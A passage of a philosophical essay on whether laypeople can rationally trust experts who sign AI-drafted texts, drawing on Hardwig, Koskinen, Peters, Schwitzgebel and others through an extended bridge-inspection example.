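# Trusting experts who sign text written by AI

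## Why it can be rational to believe an expert

People hold most of their beliefs about medicine, engineering or the climate because someone who studied the subject told them. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, which means relying on someone else for a belief when one does not have the evidence or could not assess it. They use the word "testimony" for any case of one person informing another. On many theories of knowledge, a rational person weighs the evidence alone, which leaves little room for relying on testimony. Over the last forty years, many philosophers have argued that this view is wrong, and that believing an expert on a matter one cannot check is often the most rational thing to do.

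Most of these arguments concern an expert who reports their own findings or a colleague's. Experts now also sign text that came from a language model, a program that produces prose in answer to a written request. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) lists drafting paragraphs, summarising literature and preparing replies to reviewers as common uses among researchers. Readers still see the expert's name and credentials and believe the text. Whether they still have good reason to believe it depends on why it was rational to believe experts in the first place.

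Suppose the council of a small town has to decide whether to let lorries keep crossing an old steel bridge. No councillor knows any engineering, so the council hires a licensed engineer, who inspects the bridge and reports that it can safely carry vehicles of up to 18 tonnes. The councillors believe the report and put up a weight-limit sign.

### Hardwig's argument

The usual starting point for defending belief in experts is John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Hardwig, a philosopher, opens with a list of things he believes without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding, and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these but not for all of them, because there is too much evidence, much of it is open only to people with long training,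 and life is short.

Hardwig then asks whether such beliefs are irrational. He considers a case in which an expert, A, has evidence for a proposition p, where evidence means roughly anything that counts toward establishing that p is true. A layperson, B, lacks this evidence but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. According to Hardwig, B therefore has good reasons to believe p.

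In the bridge case, p is the claim about 18 tonnes. The councillors know nothing about steel, but they know that the engineer holds a licence, that she spent two days under the bridge with instruments, and that the next town along was happy with her work. These facts support the belief that she carried out the inquiry needed to have evidence about the bridge. Hardwig says the layperson's reasons lie in what B knows about A's inquiry.

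B, who believes p because the expert A does, may fall short of A in four ways, each worse than the last. B has not done the inquiry. B lacks the competence to do it, and perhaps could never acquire it (Hardwig mentions that freshman calculus defeated him). B cannot judge the merits of A's evidence when A lays it out. And B may not understand that evidence, or see how it supports p. Hardwig holds that B's belief can be rational even when all four are true. In any complex culture, he argues, people collectively know far more that bears on each person's beliefs than that person could ever learn. If second-hand belief were irrational, individuals would become less rational as their culture learned more, which he considers absurd. This argument shows what follows from rejecting his view more clearly than it explains why second-hand reasons are good ones, but few people would want to accept that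 consequence.

Hardwig also makes the more contentious claim that B's reasons are not evidence for p. He would argue that the case for the bridge's strength consists of the engineer's measurements and calculations, so it is no better after the councillors hear about her than it was before. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this, arguing that B's good reason to believe in A's good reasons is evidence, for B, that p. On the ordinary understanding of evidence as whatever ought to raise one's confidence, Almassi seems to be right. A councillor who learns that a competent engineer passed the bridge should be more confident that it will hold. But Hardwig anticipated this dispute and noted that most of his argument needs only a weaker premise, that B's reasons depend logically on A's. That premise survives Almassi's objection. If a second engineer's measurements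 suggested that the bridge is unsafe, only the first engineer's own evidence could answer them, not what the councillors know about her licence.

B's reasons depend on A's, and this dependence can extend through other people. The council might ask the county's bridge office whether the engineer is any good, and the office might rely on an inspector who once worked with her. Each step adds a link, so B's reasons now concern a third person, C, who has grounds for thinking A's reasons are good. Hardwig allows such chains to be any length, but a chain is sound only if it ends with someone who has the necessary evidence, because nobody can establish that a bridge is strong by finding out what other people think of it. We can call this requirement the end-of-chain condition.

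B usually cannot see whether the chain meets this condition. Hardwig grants that B may have good reasons to believe p even when p is false or A has no good reasons to believe it, because a careful layperson sometimes fails to detect impostors and honest mistakes. A council that took every sensible precaution but still hired a fraud was therefore rational to believe the fraud's claims, even though there were no good reasons behind them.

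Hardwig calls the ideal of judging matters for oneself romantic, and traces it to Kant's maxim that one should think for oneself. Given enough talent and time, a person can stop depending on a particular expert. But nobody can do this in every field, and anyone who tried would end up with beliefs that were "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested". A retired teacher on the council could study structural engineering for two years and then check the report, but in the meantime she would depend on her doctor, the council's lawyer and the published values for the strength of steel. Hardwig advises most firmly against the halfway course, in which a patient reads up a little and then makes his own diagnosis. A layperson may raise objections, even good ones, but only someone with the expertise can tell whether they are good. The layperson may therefore have to accept that an objection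 fails although it still seems convincing.

This conclusion is severe, and Hardwig softens it in places. A layperson may reasonably refuse to defer on the grounds that the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, will not admit a mistake, or is covering for colleagues. These personal grounds matter much more to laypeople than to fellow experts, who can detect bias by testing the argument. When experts disagree, the rational layperson suspends belief if possible. Hardwig also concedes that picking the real experts can be "excruciating" in practice, since a person who does not know an expert's reasons is poorly placed to tell whether she is an expert.

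All of this applies to experts too. Hardwig points out that most footnotes are appeals to authority, and that an expert is often a layperson within her own field, as the 99 coauthors on one physics paper were towards each other. The bridge engineer takes her steel values from a table that others compiled. She does not have to have tested the steel herself, but somebody does.

### What makes a testifier trustworthy

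If B's reasons concern A, it matters what B should look for in A. Hardwig took this up in *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), whose argument Rolin sets out in *Trust in Science* (2020). He first turned his earlier formula into the principle of testimony: good reason to think that someone has good reasons for a claim is itself good reason to believe the claim. He then argued that whether a person can rationally think this of someone else depends on the other's moral and intellectual character. A trustworthy testifier is honest, competent, conscientious and able to assess her own knowledge.

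Honesty here requires the engineer both to believe that the bridge will carry 18 tonnes and to be truthful in claiming good reasons for that belief. If she had only a hunch but wrote as though she had measured, she would be dishonest even if the hunch was correct. Competence means knowing what counts as a good reason in the field. Hardwig ties it to character too, because becoming knowledgeable and keeping up to date take self-discipline and persistence. Conscientiousness takes the engineer to the far end of the bridge in the rain to look at the last bearing. Self-assessment leads her to write that she cannot vouch for the underwater foundations and that the council should send a diver. Self-assessment is the easiest of these to overlook, because a source can be right nearly all the time and still be unable to tell when it is about to be wrong. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*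 (2026) argues that an AI system's reliability on average does not guarantee that it will recognise the limits of its reliability in a particular case.

Some philosophers think penalties and rewards could keep experts reliable whatever their characters, a view Hardwig rejected. But pure deference is rarer than Hardwig's formula suggests. Rolin cites fieldwork by the philosopher Susann Wagenknecht in research groups, where scientists seldom believed a colleague on personal trust alone. They asked questions, checked whether the answers fitted what they already knew, and so came to understand part of the evidence. A councillor can do a little of this by asking why the limit is 18 tonnes and not 25, and noticing if the answer makes no sense.

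### Trust, reliance and two kinds of dependence

The councillors depend on both the bridge and the engineer. They would be disappointed if the bridge gave way, but betrayed if the engineer had invented her readings. Many philosophers use this difference to separate trust from mere reliance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the main proposals for what trust adds. For Annette Baier it is reliance on the other person's goodwill, and for Katherine Hawley it is a commitment by the other person. In one of Hawley's examples, a colleague regularly brings too much lunch and I eat the leftovers. I rely on him, but I have no right to feel betrayed on the day he brings less, because he never undertook to feed me.

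Dormandy's overview of the debate, *Introduction* (2020), describes the difference in terms of two kinds of expectation. Expecting that someone will do something is a prediction, while expecting it of them is a demand. Kant's neighbours supposedly set their clocks by his punctual daily walk. They predicted the walk but did not demand it, so they would have had no complaint if he had overslept. The councillors predict that the engineer's figure is right, and they also demand that she take the trouble to get it right.

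On the common view, trust is appropriate only towards someone who can answer for what they do. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, reports it as largely accepted that collaborative science needs such trust, and that it can exist only between agents whom others can hold accountable. It is less clear whether this rules out machines permanently. Karen Jones, whom the encyclopedia quotes, held that we can rely on machinery but trust only agents, though she allowed that an agent might be artificial. Dormandy accepts that people speak of trusting software in a looser sense, but sets that sense aside. If a current language model gives the council a wrong figure, the council can stop using it, but the model never made the council a commitment that it could break.

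Dependence also varies with how much the dependent person could check. In *Opaque and Translucent Epistemic Dependence in Collaborative Scientific Practice* (2014), Wagenknecht calls a scientist opaquely dependent on a colleague if she lacks the expertise to do the colleague's part of the work herself and to assess it in depth. If she has that expertise but left the work to the colleague, her dependence is translucent. Many cases lie in between, because people often have some knowledge of a neighbouring specialty, but not enough. In *Collaborative Practice, Epistemic Dependence and Opacity* (2018), Jebeile applied this distinction to the processing of images from the Herschel space telescope, where several teams transform the data in turn, each working from the previous team's output. A team that depends opaquely on the previous step will pass on an error without noticing, and the error then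 affects every later step.

Wagenknecht and Jebeile wrote about scientists. A layperson's dependence on an expert is nearly always opaque, and Hardwig's four shortfalls describe it. The more interesting question is how the expert depends on whoever or whatever supplied the expert's material.

### Three norms

The reasons Hardwig and the philosophers of trust give the layperson for believing an expert fall fairly naturally under three norms, though none of these philosophers groups them in quite this way.

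Personal competence requires that the expert has done the inquiry, understands the evidence and knows where her understanding stops. It combines Hardwig's competence and self-assessment with the end-of-chain condition. The word "competence" is ambiguous, because an engineer may be competent in general, meaning she could work out a safe load, without having worked it out for this bridge. A licence is evidence of the general ability. The end-of-chain condition requires evidence about this particular bridge, and it is the norm that connects the councillors' belief to the bridge.

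To be accountable, an expert must bear the consequences if her claim turns out badly and be able to give her reasons when asked. Accountability also includes honesty, because by signing the report she tells the council that she believes what it says and has grounds for it. The councillors may therefore demand something of the engineer, which they cannot do with a shelf, and they have someone to call back when a crack appears.

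When an expert's reputation is at stake, a layperson has a reason to think she took care on this occasion, which is what laypeople find hardest to observe. The stakes are not evidence about steel or about an engineer's ability. They can also affect whether a layperson has grounds for refusing to defer. An engineer with a reputation to protect has a motive for accuracy that may outweigh a client's wish for a cheap answer, but the same reputation can tempt her to hide a mistake.

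An expert can meet one of the norms of competence, accountability and stakes without meeting the others, even when no computer is involved. A retired engineer with no practice left to protect may know exactly what the bridge will bear. A head of department may answer, legally and in public, for reports he could not explain. A fashionable consultant may have a great reputation at stake and be wrong about the steel. A traditional engineer gives the council all three, so it never has to ask which of them its confidence depends on.

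### Three grades of AI drafting

From here on, "AI drafting" means that an expert has a language model write some or all of a text and issues it under their own name. "Sign-off" means that the expert adopts the text and becomes accountable for it. The model's contribution can range from polishing what the expert wrote, to composing a text from the expert's notes, to supplying the judgement itself.

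Publishers already distinguish polishing from composing. *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), from the STM Association, a trade body for scientific publishers, lists nine uses of AI and separates tidying an author's language from generating text from prompts. It has no class for a model that supplies the author's judgement, in part because it doesn't cover the use of AI in research itself. *Delegating Before Learning* (Ren and Cho, 2026), an interview study of students who use AI for their academic messages, describes a broader range of roles: corrector, polisher, composer, advisor and deliberator, which works out the message as well as writing it. Ren and Cho observe that somewhere along this range the student changes from an author whose text the system reviews to a reviewer of the system's text. The analysis covers six students, writing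 mostly emails to instructors, so it shows that people move through these roles but not how often experts do.

The grade does not show how well anyone checked the result. Xexéo treats how a text was generated and how it was evaluated as separate questions, and points out that a passage written wholly by a model may still get a full review. A reader therefore needs to ask both questions about each version of the bridge report. Hardwig was writing about people who inform other people, so applying his condition here extends it to a case he did not discuss.

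Suppose first that the engineer inspects the bridge, does the calculations, writes the report and asks a model to improve the English. She has evidence for every claim she wrote and can explain all of it, and her reputation is still at stake. Competence is the norm most at risk, but only in small details. The model might change "I saw no corrosion on the bearings I could reach" to "the bearings show no corrosion", a broader claim for which nobody has evidence. She will probably catch the change if she rereads the report, because she remembers which bearings she could not reach.

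Now suppose that she does the inspection and the calculations but gives the model her notes: thickness readings, a list of defects, the calculated capacity, and the figure of 18 tonnes. The model returns eleven pages. The main finding is still hers and rests on her own work, but the model has added connecting text, including a remark that the hairline cracks in the deck come from changes in temperature. This is often true of bridges, but no one checked it for this one. Her competence therefore now varies from sentence to sentence, and where she had no evidence beforehand, it depends on what she does between receiving the draft and signing it. Her dependence on the model is translucent, since she could examine the cracks and decide for herself. Her accountability and stakes are formally unchanged, but they must now motivate her to read eleven fluent pages as critically as if an assistant she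 barely knew had written them.

In the last version, she uploads photographs, readings and old drawings, and asks the model what weight limit the bridge should have. It gives 18 tonnes and shows a calculation. The answer looks right to her, and she signs. If she could have done the calculation in an afternoon, her dependence is translucent, and she has the general competence but does not use it. If the calculation requires knowledge of metal fatigue, which she never studied, she depends on the model opaquely, much as the councillors depend on her. She has not done the inquiry, could not do it, and cannot judge its merits. She then lacks the competence that the end-of-chain condition requires, so the condition fails unless something else can fill the place at the end of the chain.

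The engineer is still accountable in that the council can sue her or complain to the licensing board, but she can't explain her conclusion. If a councillor asks why the limit is 18 tonnes and not 25, she can only read out the page the councillor already has. She still has almost as much to lose as if she had done the calculations herself, because a collapse would ruin her either way. That would change only if clients came to blame the software instead.

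*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an ethics opinion from the US National Society of Professional Engineers, considers an engineer who used AI to prepare two documents about a groundwater site. The engineer checked one, a report on a contaminant, thoroughly against journal articles, but gave the other, a set of design plans, only a cursory look. The client found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local rules. The society's ethics board found no fault with how the engineer had checked the report, though it objected to the lack of citations and to the sharing of the client's data. It held that the engineer had not been in "responsible charge" of the plans, which means taking an active part in the work from conception to completion. Reviewing documents afterwards, without having helped to design them, does not qualify.

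The opinion suggests that engineers, too, see a large difference between help with the writing and help with the engineering. It cannot show how much of the difference comes from the grade and how much from the checking, because the plans, where the model made the engineering choices, were also what the engineer barely read. Applied strictly, the definition of responsible charge would also condemn a design that a model made and an engineer checked line by line.

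That client knew enough to find the errors, and even remarked that the report read as if two people had written it, but the town council doesn't have that knowledge. All three versions of the bridge report could contain the same words and carry the same seal, and the councillors would know the same things about the engineer each time: her licence, her two days under the bridge, and the nearby town that was satisfied with her work. By Hardwig's standard, they might be equally rational in believing all three. But the chain behind the figure of 18 tonnes is certain to end with a person who has the evidence for it only in the first two.

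## The view that an AI draft can leave nobody who knows

Suppose again that the engineer uploads her readings, takes the figure of 18 tonnes from the model, and signs because the calculation looks right. The councillors rely on her, and she relies on the model. Hardwig's chain must end with a person who has the evidence, and it is hard to say who that is here. The engineer agreed with a calculation that she could not have done herself. The people who built the model have never heard of the bridge. The people who wrote the textbooks it was trained on knew a great deal about steel in general, but nothing about the steel in this bridge. On one view of AI drafting, it follows that nobody knows what the bridge can carry, even if 18 tonnes happens to be correct.

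The councillors may still be rational to believe the signer. But when a second engineer arrives with worrying measurements, she cannot answer him, and the town must begin the inquiry it thought it had already paid for.

The philosopher Eamon Duede argues that scientists justify belief in an instrument's reliability differently from belief in an expert's, and that belief in the reliability of deep learning, the technique behind language models, reduces to neither. If he is right, the councillors cannot apply their reasons for believing an engineer to her software. This makes it harder to put the model itself at the end of the chain on the grounds that it processed the readings.

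### Koskinen's argument

Koskinen gives the most developed argument that AI can leave a chain with nobody who knows. The argument is about science that uses image classifiers and simulations.

1. Scientists depend on colleagues' work that they cannot check, so they cannot do modern research without trusting one another.
2. Trust of this kind makes sense only towards agents who can answer for what they do.
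3. A scientist may rely on an instrument she does not understand, provided that somebody trustworthy understands it and takes responsibility for it.
4. Nobody, including the developers, can fully understand how many of the AI systems now in use reach their results.
5. Scientists who rely on these systems therefore depend on something that no trustworthy person can fully answer for.

Koskinen calls the claim that science needs trust the "necessary trust view". In a large team, nobody can vouch for the whole result, and rechecking every member's work would remove most of the benefit of dividing it. Members have to assume that their colleagues were honest and careful. They also have to accept their colleagues' decisions about risk, a point Koskinen takes from the philosopher Torsten Wilholt. Researchers constantly trade the risk of one kind of error against the risk of another, as the bridge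 engineer does when she has to choose between two conflicting thickness readings. Peer review, training and good records provide a check on this trust, but they work only if people carry them out honestly.

Few of these philosophers said much about instruments, so Koskinen had to reconstruct the premise about them. In her example, people who cross a bridge trust its engineers and builders, not the structure. Similarly, a biologist who uses a microscope she does not understand depends on the people who made it. Some philosophers hold that a climber can trust a rope, in the sense of not questioning it. Koskinen does not dispute that people can feel this way, but she asks when a responsible scientist would be justified in acting on that feeling.

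Her premise about AI uses a definition from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A process is opaque to a person who does not know everything about it that is relevant to knowing its results, and essentially opaque if her nature makes it impossible for her to know all of this. A biologist can overcome ordinary opacity by taking a course in optics, but nobody can overcome the essential kind, because the computation is too fast and complex for any person or group to follow. Koskinen describes an experiment in which Tom Brown and colleagues designed a patch that made image classifiers report a toaster, whatever else was in the photograph. The reason is still not entirely clear. A scientist will probably notice if a classifier labels a seagull a toaster, but she would have difficulty noticing a subtler mistake.

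Koskinen argues that, until recently, when a scientist relied on something they couldn't check, some other person had understood it and could answer for it. She thinks this was true only because of the tools scientists had, and that it no longer is.

One way to avoid this conclusion would be to treat the scientist and the machine as a single knower. Some philosophers already argue that a notebook or an instrument can become part of how a person thinks. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard accept this if the person can respond when the process goes wrong, and Koskinen replies that the user of an opaque classifier often cannot. Andy Clark drops their condition because nobody monitors their own memory either, but he expects people to accept the tool's output more or less automatically. Koskinen replies that computer scientists do not treat AI output this way. Oddly, an engineer who signs the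 model's calculation without reading it would meet Clark's condition, while one who checks it line by line would not.

### From classifiers to drafts

Koskinen mentions large language models only in passing, as a possible source of plagiarism, and only part of her argument applies to drafting. A classifier returns a label through a computation that nobody can follow. The process by which the model reached 18 tonnes is just as opaque, but the draft report includes reasons for the figure. Another engineer can work through its thickness readings, formula and value for the strength of steel by hand.

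This difference matters because of Koskinen's account of justification. She grants that human minds are partly opaque, even to their owners. Science copes because researchers must justify their claims with public reasons that others can examine, and these reasons need not resemble the thinking that led to the claims. For similar reasons, Koskinen sees no problem when an opaque system suggests a hypothesis that people then justify by other means. By this standard, a correct calculation supports the figure of 18 tonnes even if a neural network wrote it down first.

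If an engineer understands the calculation, works through it, and confirms its assumptions, such as that the old drawings still match the bridge, she has the evidence and the chain ends with her.

Drafting is closer to Koskinen's cases where the page leaves something out. Suppose the model averaged the thickness readings when it should have used the worst one. A reader can see the average, but nothing on the page prompts her to consider the worst reading. Choosing the average also settled how much risk the town should bear, and by Wilholt's argument somebody should be answerable for that. Bare assertions are even harder to check. The model gave no reasons for its claim that temperature changes caused the hairline cracks, so the reader can check it only by going back to the bridge.

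In Humphreys's terms, the engineer's ignorance of metal fatigue is curable, because a specialist could check her report or she could learn the subject. Koskinen's worry is that nobody can know how a classifier reached its result. With an AI draft, the worry is that nobody knows whether the figure is right, although somebody could find out. That is easier to fix, but the town is no better off until someone fixes it, because Hardwig's condition requires a person who has the evidence, not just one who could get it.

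### Whether anyone has to understand the machine

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, agrees with Koskinen that science needs trust between people, but denies that such trust requires anyone to understand the machine. He points out that many AI systems used in science are transparent, and that simple ones often perform as well as complex ones. The engineer cannot rely on such a system, because no simple, transparent program will write her report.

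His main objection applies to opaque systems too. Taking responsibility for a system might mean fully understanding its inner workings, or it might mean being able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Peters thinks Koskinen's argument depends on the first, more demanding meaning, and that nothing could satisfy it. A parent cannot fully explain why a three-year-old behaves as he does, but still answers for the damage he causes. Researchers don't fully understand how their own minds reach conclusions either, so on the demanding meaning they could not take responsibility even for those. Peters also fears that this meaning would let AI companies disclaim responsibility for a product because it is opaque.

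The example of the child is not enough to support Peters's argument. When a parent pays for a broken window, the neighbours get their money but don't learn why the ball went through it. A layperson deciding what to believe needs someone who knows, and liability doesn't ensure that anyone does.

In an answer that Peters quotes in his second paper, Koskinen similarly wrote that developers may be morally and in some cases legally responsible for a tool without being able to take "informed epistemic responsibility" for it. In her view, trust in a researcher is rational only if someone can, on request, describe the basis of the classifications and explain the criteria for particular ones. Otherwise nobody can guarantee that the choices made along the way were acceptable. She also argued that scientists are not in the same position as machines, because scientists can publish everything their colleagues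 need to judge whether a conclusion is valid.

Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, responds with the case of a neuroradiologist who makes a preliminary diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. She justifies it by pointing to amyloid plaques, a sign of the disease, in one region of the brain, and by saying that she trained on thousands of such scans and that her previous diagnoses were highly accurate. This seems a strong justification, although she has not described what went on in her head and could not do so. Peters argues that software can give similar reasons for a classifier's output. Some programs produce post hoc explanations, which estimate afterwards which features of an image or record mattered most to the result. Developers can test an explanation by masking those features and seeing whether the classifier does worse.

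Peters concedes that these methods may still need a lot of work, and *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) also acknowledges that recent experiments have exposed limitations. But Peters thinks that empirical science always involves some uncertainty, and that trust can come in degrees to match it.

Peters seems right that Koskinen's demand, taken strictly, would disqualify people as well as machines. Koskinen's point about public reasons is harder to answer, as the neuroradiologist's case helps to show. Another doctor can look at the plaques and disagree about what they mean. The neuroradiologist's training and record of accuracy show only that she is usually right, which is a good reason to believe her but gives a colleague no information about this patient's brain. A language model can produce pages of reasons like the plaques, which the engineer can examine if she has the expertise.

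If the engineer lacks the expertise, Peters's conditions for trust do not help her much. He asks that AI experts verify and validate the system, that scientists in the field help to design and update it, that developers keep monitoring and constraining it, and that its explanations be understandable and sufficiently faithful to how it works. The developers of a classifier for brain scans could do all this, but the developers of a general-purpose model would struggle to do it for load limits on old steel bridges, or for the thousands of other subjects on which experts use the model. In practice the monitoring falls to the engineer, who could not judge the calculation she signed.

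### AlphaFold2

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, drops the requirement that anyone understand the system. His counterexample to Koskinen is AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Laboratories have determined roughly 300,000 protein structures by experiment, and AI has now predicted more than 200 million. Nobody can fully explain how AlphaFold2 arrives at any of its predictions. Ortmann argues that scientists may still rely on it if empirical tests have convincingly established that it is reliable for their purpose. They then have to trust only the researchers who did the testing.

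This puts a person back at the end of the chain, though she knows something different from what Hardwig's expert knows. A tester knows how often the program is right about proteins of a certain kind, but she knows the structure of this protein only through the program. Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, observes that researchers have not tested most of the individual predictions either, and that they take them at face value in further modelling, for instance in drug discovery, where experiments come much later. This may satisfy someone who thinks that scientific knowledge belongs to whole communities, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks that at least one individual must have the evidence for each claim.

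Reliability may not be enough in medicine either. In *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) argue that although medical AI is often very accurate, its opacity undermines what doctors know when the stakes are high. The bridge engineer is in much the same position. She might know that the model gets nine load ratings in ten right and still not know whether its rating for this bridge is right.

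Ortmann's answer also requires that someone has tested the model on this kind of work. AlphaFold2 only predicts protein structures, and researchers can compare its predictions with structures measured in laboratories. A bridge report contains a load limit, a list of defects, an explanation of the cracks and advice on when to inspect again. A model could be very good at load limits and poor at explaining cracks. Even computational reliabilists, who hold that a good enough record justifies relying on an opaque system, would want a record for each of these tasks.

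### What an expert's own words tell a reader

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that something is lost even when an expert reads an AI draft and agrees with it. He made this argument in July 2026 on his blog, The Splintered Mind, to explain why he does not want AI-written emails about philosophy and why he thinks journals should reject AI-written papers. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes the post at length and includes a long discussion by readers.

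Readers have limited time and skill, so they can't judge the evidence in a text entirely on its merits. They have to decide what to read, which details to check, and how far to let an author's way of putting things influence their own thinking. To do so, they look for evidence about the evidence, such as whether a respected colleague wrote the paper or a demanding journal accepted it. Schwitzgebel thinks it also helps to know that an expert composed the words herself, because readers have less reason to take the same text seriously if she merely assented to a model's words.

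Probability theory gives a precise way to state this. A text "screens off" its origin if, once a reader has the text, learning who produced it should not change their confidence in a claim it makes:

P(claim | text, origin) = P(claim | text)

This holds for a reader who can fully assess the text. The councillors can assess almost none of the bridge report, so nearly all their confidence comes from what they know about its origin. Schwitzgebel was writing about philosophers reading philosophy, but his argument applies even more strongly to laypeople.

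He gives two reasons why approving a text is worth less than writing it. First, experts respond to features of their subject that they may not be aware of, and these responses affect the words they choose. Second, reading is more passive than writing, so a reader can easily let an approximate word stand where a writer would have had to look for the right one. The engineer would probably notice if a model broadened her own careful sentence about the bearings. If the model had written the broad version first, she might have approved it, because it is nearly what she thinks.

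One reader of Daily Nous described an experience that fits this view. The reader gave an AI model some half-finished papers to continue, found parts of the reasoning hard to follow, and had no confidence that they made sense. The reader had always assumed that difficult passages by human authors were worth the effort. Philosophers also seem to rely a good deal on trust in the author when they read their peers.

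Schwitzgebel's most vulnerable premise is that human experts think better than language models. Another reader called it self-satisfied, and there is some evidence on both sides. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a three-year study in which 16 philosophers assessed anonymised answers to philosophical questions and discussed the role of AI. As they became more familiar with AI, they increasingly recognised its formal competence, but also drew sharper boundaries around what they regarded as genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have learned to see a real difference, or they may have moved the boundary to exclude the machines, and we can't tell which from a study of 16 people.

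The philosopher Matthew Braham, who also commented, asked whether an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, would be worth reading. Kris Rhodes replied that if a computer merely claimed to have such a proof, the answer was a "hard no", though this might change in a few years. Braham also gave the real example of the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who had just used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra. Other mathematicians had begun checking it. How much it helps to know that a machine wrote a text therefore depends on the machine's record, and in some fields machine authorship may now count in the text's favour.

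But mathematicians can check a proof. Rhodes and Patrick Lin pointed out that most philosophical arguments allow no such check, and a councillor cannot check a bridge report either. Readers also want more than correctness. Kenny Easwaran recalled talking with someone at OpenAI who had generated about 1,000 mathematical papers with AI in a few weeks. Several dozen seemed to contain correct proofs of open problems, but only about ten were worth reading. That is one person's estimate, heard second-hand, but it suggests that a text can contain a correct result without being useful.

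Dale Miller also objected that knowing a competent philosopher wrote a paper helps when one finds it on the internet, but hardly matters once the leading journal *Ethics* has published it. Another reader replied that published papers vary greatly in quality, and that the author has usually thought about the topic far more than the referees. Both seem right to some extent. Journals have found the question difficult too. Daily Nous reported that *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published an article that an AI had largely written, and then decided to prohibit AI-authored content. The councillors have no referee, so Miller's objection helps them only if another engineer reviews the report.

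Schwitzgebel's argument also assumes that readers can find out how a text was written. Eli Alshanetsky agreed that an expert's wording is valuable, but objected that journals cannot require it without a public way to verify it. They would have to rely on authors' pledges and editors' hunches, which would favour people the editors already trust. Verification may be getting easier. Weinberg (2026), in *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia*, reports on a preprint about whether AI models can identify a writer from a single text. According to the preprint, the models can tell whether a human or an AI wrote a text, and the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, also named the reviewer behind 56% of private peer reviews.

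This supports Schwitzgebel's claim that wording carries traces of its author, but it doesn't show that the traces have anything to do with expertise. They could be habits such as a fondness for the word "moreover". Identifying a text as AI-written also wouldn't show how carefully the expert had checked it.

### Whether generated text is testimony

Schwitzgebel thinks that an expert's assent to AI text is worth something, though less than her own writing. The forum essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), by a writer who uses the name TsviBT, makes the stronger claim that text from a large language model (LLM) is not testimony at all. TsviBT argues that people who read or listen to someone care mainly about the thinking behind the words. In TsviBT's view, AI text as of 2025 had no thinking of the relevant kind behind it, so nobody should share it as though a person had written it.

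Much of the essay is about what it means to assert something. A person who asserts a claim implies that she believes it, that she came to believe it in a way that tends to produce true beliefs, and that she will explain it if asked. She also stakes some of her reputation, so that others can keep track of how often she is right. If someone posts AI text that turns out to be wrong and then says it was only AI text, she is trying to escape the loss of reputation she risked by posting it.

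TsviBT also wants listeners to be able to trace claims to their source. Suppose David thinks the group should shun Alice because Carol says she is a liar and Bob says she is a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got this from Eve, David has only one witness. AI text makes such tracing difficult because it tends to repeat a rough consensus with no indication of who vouches for any of it. In the bridge report, the remark about temperature and cracks may reflect what many engineers have written about other bridges. If the council asks two engineers who use the same model, it may think it has two opinions when it has one.

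TsviBT argues that sharing AI text is never a good idea. If the text says something surprising and the sender has not investigated, she does not know whether it is true. If she has investigated, she could write something better herself. If the text says nothing surprising, there is little point in sending it. The claim that a sender who has investigated could write something better is weak. An engineer who did the inspection and the calculations may write slow and muddled prose, and a clear draft that she has corrected may serve the council better. TsviBT partly allows for this, conceding that the objection to sharing AI text weakens the more a person changes the text.

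A reader of the essay compared two hypothetical posts. One contains a 2,000-digit number that disproves a famous conjecture in arithmetic and that anyone can easily verify. The other contains accounts of human rights abuses, supposedly collected by interviewing Vietnam veterans. If a model produced both, the number is as valuable as before, but the accounts are worthless. A bridge report contains both kinds of material. Readers who know engineering can check the calculation, just as anyone can check the number. But "I saw no corrosion on the bearings I could reach" is like the veterans' accounts, because its value depends on someone having gone and looked.

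Other readers objected to the claim that no thinking lies behind AI text, because GPT-5, an OpenAI model, could write code, correct itself and look up information during a task, which looks much like investigating. TsviBT replied that it did not do the kind of investigating that creates new concepts. Alpöge's work with Claude Fable 5 suggests that this part of the essay is out of date. But TsviBT also held that even if a model has a mind, its text is not the testimony of the person who sends it, and this position does not depend on what models can do. In the bridge case, a better model might know what the bridge can carry without the engineer knowing it.

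One reader agreed that people should not pass off AI text as their own but thought the reason had little to do with AI. Nearly the same problem would arise if someone paid a ghostwriter to expand a rough draft and then did not read the result closely. The reader suggested that this seldom mattered before because ghostwriters cost much more than a model does. The comparison also suggests how the engineer can still be someone who knows whether her report is right. People don't mind that a ghostwriter chose the words of a memoir if the events are the client's own and the client has read the book. The engineer's report is similar if every claim in it rests on her own inspection or on something she has since checked. The remark about temperature and cracks does not meet that standard until she goes back and looks at the cracks.

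## The view that signing the text is enough

A witness to a road accident tells a police officer what she saw. The officer types it up in police language, and the witness reads and signs it. The statement is her testimony, not the officer's, although the officer chose nearly every word. A second view holds that an expert who signs a model's draft is in the same position. Readers believe her because, by signing, she takes responsibility for what the text says, no matter who wrote it.

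Schuklenk (2026), in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, defends a plain version of this view. He has edited the journal *Bioethics* for 25 years, and he reports that some people now send it two or three article-length manuscripts a week on a wide range of topics. He thinks editors should stop asking who wrote them, since they cannot reliably find out. He argues that a journal needs a person it can identify and sanction, who vouches that the claims are accurate and the sources genuine. In his view, anyone who has "reviewed, fact-checked and approved" an AI draft can do this. But a scholar who submits three articles a week on three subjects probably does not have time to check them all before signing.

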